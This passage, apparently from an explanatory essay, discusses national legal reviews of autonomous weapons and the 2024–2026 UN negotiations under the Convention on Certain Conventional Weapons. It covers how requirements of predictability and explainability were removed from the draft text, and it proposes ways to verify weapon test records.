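The United States has likewise preferred existing law and voluntary commitments to a new treaty. In 2023 it launched a political declaration on military AI, which more than fifty states later endorsed. Its measures include legal reviews, but they are not binding.

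There is also a practical argument for national review. A state's own reviewer can read classified test results, question the engineers and order more trials. An international body would probably get a summary months late, and the government would choose what it included.

Supporters add that states can learn from one another voluntarily. Lawyers and officials met in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 to compare how they review weapons, and planned a document called "Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons". It is unclear whether a final version has appeared.

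Such sharing could be useful even if every test result stayed secret. An army that discovered its tank recogniser was detecting mud instead of tanks could advise other armies to vary the ground in their test pictures, without revealing which weapon had the fault. But this only helps states that already review their weapons and want to do it better. Russia's argument has the same weakness, because a law can apply fully to a weapon that no lawyer has examined.

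### The case against

The law sets no maximum error rate, so two careful states could look at the same trials of the same munition and disagree. One might accept a 1% chance per flight of hitting a civilian vehicle, and the other 10%. The people in those vehicles usually live in a third country, and they cannot appeal either decision.

Pressure from the armed forces makes a lenient decision more likely in wartime. A reviewer who refuses a weapon may hear within days about soldiers who died without it, but may never hear about the civilians whom the refusal saved. British review lawyers usually stay in the post for three years, so they may later return to the service whose weapons they reviewed. The Pentagon has also cut the staff who check its tests.

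An army's own interest in weapons that work covers only part of what the law protects. The army has a reason to avoid hitting a tractor, because the munition was meant for a tank. But a recogniser that found every tank and also attacked one bus in twenty might still be an excellent weapon from the army's point of view.

Nobody outside the state audits its weapons reviewers. In civil aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, has audited national safety regulators since 1999. Its auditors check whether a state has adequate laws, qualified inspectors and working procedures, and leave the approval of aircraft to the state. Auditors of weapons reviews could similarly check whether the reviewer sees the raw test data and has an engineer to consult, and they would not need to see any secret results to do so.

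Such an audit would expose states that have no real procedure, but it could miss a bad decision made by a state that has one. The US aviation regulator approved the 737 MAX even though the United States has generally scored well in the aviation audits.

A domestic auditor could look more closely. The US Government Accountability Office already examines classified Pentagon programmes, and could check whether a weapon's reviewer had seen any trials in towns. That would be a real improvement in a state with a strong legislature, but many states have no auditor that their armed forces would obey.

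### The proposal to ban unpredictable weapons

The ICRC wants international rules to decide some of these cases in advance. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, it called for a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. The ban would cover weapons designed to be unpredictable and weapons used in an unpredictable way.

This definition is stricter than a test of prediction alone. It requires an explanation of the weapon's effects, but not necessarily of every weight in its network. For example, an engineer who could say that a recogniser attacks buses when they stand on mud would have explained an effect. The word "sufficiently" leaves open the hardest part, which is how much understanding is enough and who judges it.

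The ICRC relies on limits on targets as well as predictability. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A tank normally remains a military target, but a civilian bus can become one while it carries soldiers and stop being one after they get off, perhaps before the weapon strikes.

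Limits on targets are easier for outsiders to check. A brochure, a video or a wrecked drone might show that a weapon's makers trained it to attack people, but would not reveal its error rate in the rain. These limits would apply equally to a weapon that engineers fully understood. They would not help much if a weapon meant to attack only tanks mistook a bus for one.

### How the words left the UN text

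From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts worked on a possible agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a single draft, which delegates called the rolling text.

The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* would prohibit using a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law, or the law of war). The draft also says that states "should" hold legal reviews and review any modification that significantly affects how the weapon selects targets or what effects it is expected to have. It encourages states to exchange practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It does not use the words "predictable" or "explainable".

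In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, asked the experts to restore language on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and by July all four were back. The ICRC working paper describes them as requirements in paragraph 39(c) of the new draft. It argues that these requirements and the ban on effects nobody can anticipate together put the existing rule against indiscriminate weapons into practice.

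IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day of the final session. They removed the requirements that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner and that people check AI-identified targets before an attack. Officials had switched off the cameras and asked civil society observers to leave.

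The campaign group Human Rights Watch, also quoted by IANS, said the final report had dropped explainability, traceability and references to design and development as well. The last omission matters because legal reviews are supposed to start during design and development.

US Directive 3000.09 already calls for technology that relevant staff can explain, and President Trump's June 2026 memorandum requires national security AI to be reliable. The US government seems willing to set these standards for itself, but not to let other governments judge its weapons by them. In NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), a Human Rights Watch official similarly described the American team as ready to defend "U.S. military autonomy". The State Department did not answer the Post's questions.

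The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report's measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. A reviewer could still use that requirement to insist on trials in towns and on paved roads. The wording on legal reviews may even have become firmer. Hours before the adoption, Turkey's delegate listed the paragraph on reviews among those that used "must". Turkey accepted the word on the understanding that it created no new obligations for any state.

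The report's definition might also widen what needs a review. It covers any set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that could select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the new wording could include sensors and analysis software that might only feed data to an autonomous weapon, and that Article 36 could then apply to them. In a large network, a radar might find the target one day and a drone the next, so a reviewer could not always know in advance which combination to test.

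### What the states decided in November

Many governments wanted to turn the experts' text into a treaty. In September 2025, 42 states called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" in a joint statement read out by Brazil (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By August 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on that basis, including 66 parties to the convention. Those 66 are just over half of its 128 parties, but the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

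Supporters remained fairly united after the late deletions. Austria told the preparatory meeting that the result was well below its expectations, but still wanted the agreed text to become the basis for negotiating a protocol. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also describes the adopted text as a sufficient foundation.

Britain and China were more guarded. The British delegate welcomed the report and asked for a new mandate to build on it, but did not call for binding rules. China supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate that every party could accept. In 2022 it had proposed banning a narrow class of autonomous weapons, with features such as being impossible to stop once activated and learning in ways that exceed human expectations. Such a ban would probably not cover an opaque munition with frozen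 weights and an off switch.

The Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations.

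Løvold, who works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, describes how the wording changed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on the last morning, the text on the screen still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three.

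The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it less favourably. States may agree on something by 2028, but until then reviewers will have no new international rule on how predictable an autonomous weapon has to be.

### Who would decide that a weapon is too unpredictable?

Suppose states adopted the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. An army then uses the fictional munition in open country, and outside investigators document four attacks on buses and tractors. The army replies that its munition made no mistakes in 3,000 trials, but the trials are secret.

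Four mistakes could fit that claim or nearly disprove it, depending on how many munitions the army launched. If each munition passes ten civilian vehicles, 4,000 launches would mean 40,000 vehicles passed and an error rate of 1 in 10,000, which is lower than the trials could show. Only 40 launches would mean 400 vehicles passed and an error rate of 1 in 100. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, four or more mistakes among 400 vehicles would happen less than once in a thousand such campaigns.

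The investigators probably don't know the number of launches, which is usually secret too. They may also have missed some mistakes, because attacks that hurt nobody, such as one on an empty tractor, often go unreported.

If the army's own government applies the ban, the reviewer will look at the same trials as before and probably reach the same answer. The ban would not give anyone else the evidence, but it would give the reviewer a clearer reason to refuse a weapon. It would also bind states that join the new treaty but have not joined the Protocol.

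A court could decide after the event. The judges in Martić's case had the Orkan's firing tables and an expert who could explain them, but no such tables exist for a new munition with a learned recogniser, so the court would need the army's test records. In 1997 appeals judges at the same tribunal ruled in Tihomir Blaškić's case that a state could not withhold evidence simply by invoking national security, although judges could examine sensitive documents in private. The International Criminal Court's statute makes it easier for states to refuse, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined that court.

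International inspectors could examine a weapon before anyone used it, as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit factories. But an army could load a different network into its munitions an hour after the inspectors left, much more easily than it could rebuild a chemical plant.

Engineers can partly address this by calculating a cryptographic hash of the network, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one weight. The state could deposit this hash and another for the test records with an international body on the day the reviewer signs the approval. Neither would reveal anything useful about the weapon. After a disputed attack, the state could show the full files to a few judges or inspectors, who would recalculate the hashes to check whether anyone had changed the files since the approval.

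The state could still refuse to open the files, although refusing would look bad. Even genuine records can document poor tests. Before anyone found out about the mud, an honest reviewer of the tank recogniser would have concluded that its effects were predictable, and every file would have supported that conclusion. An inspector who saw the pictures as well as the 99% score could at least ask why none of the tanks was on a road.
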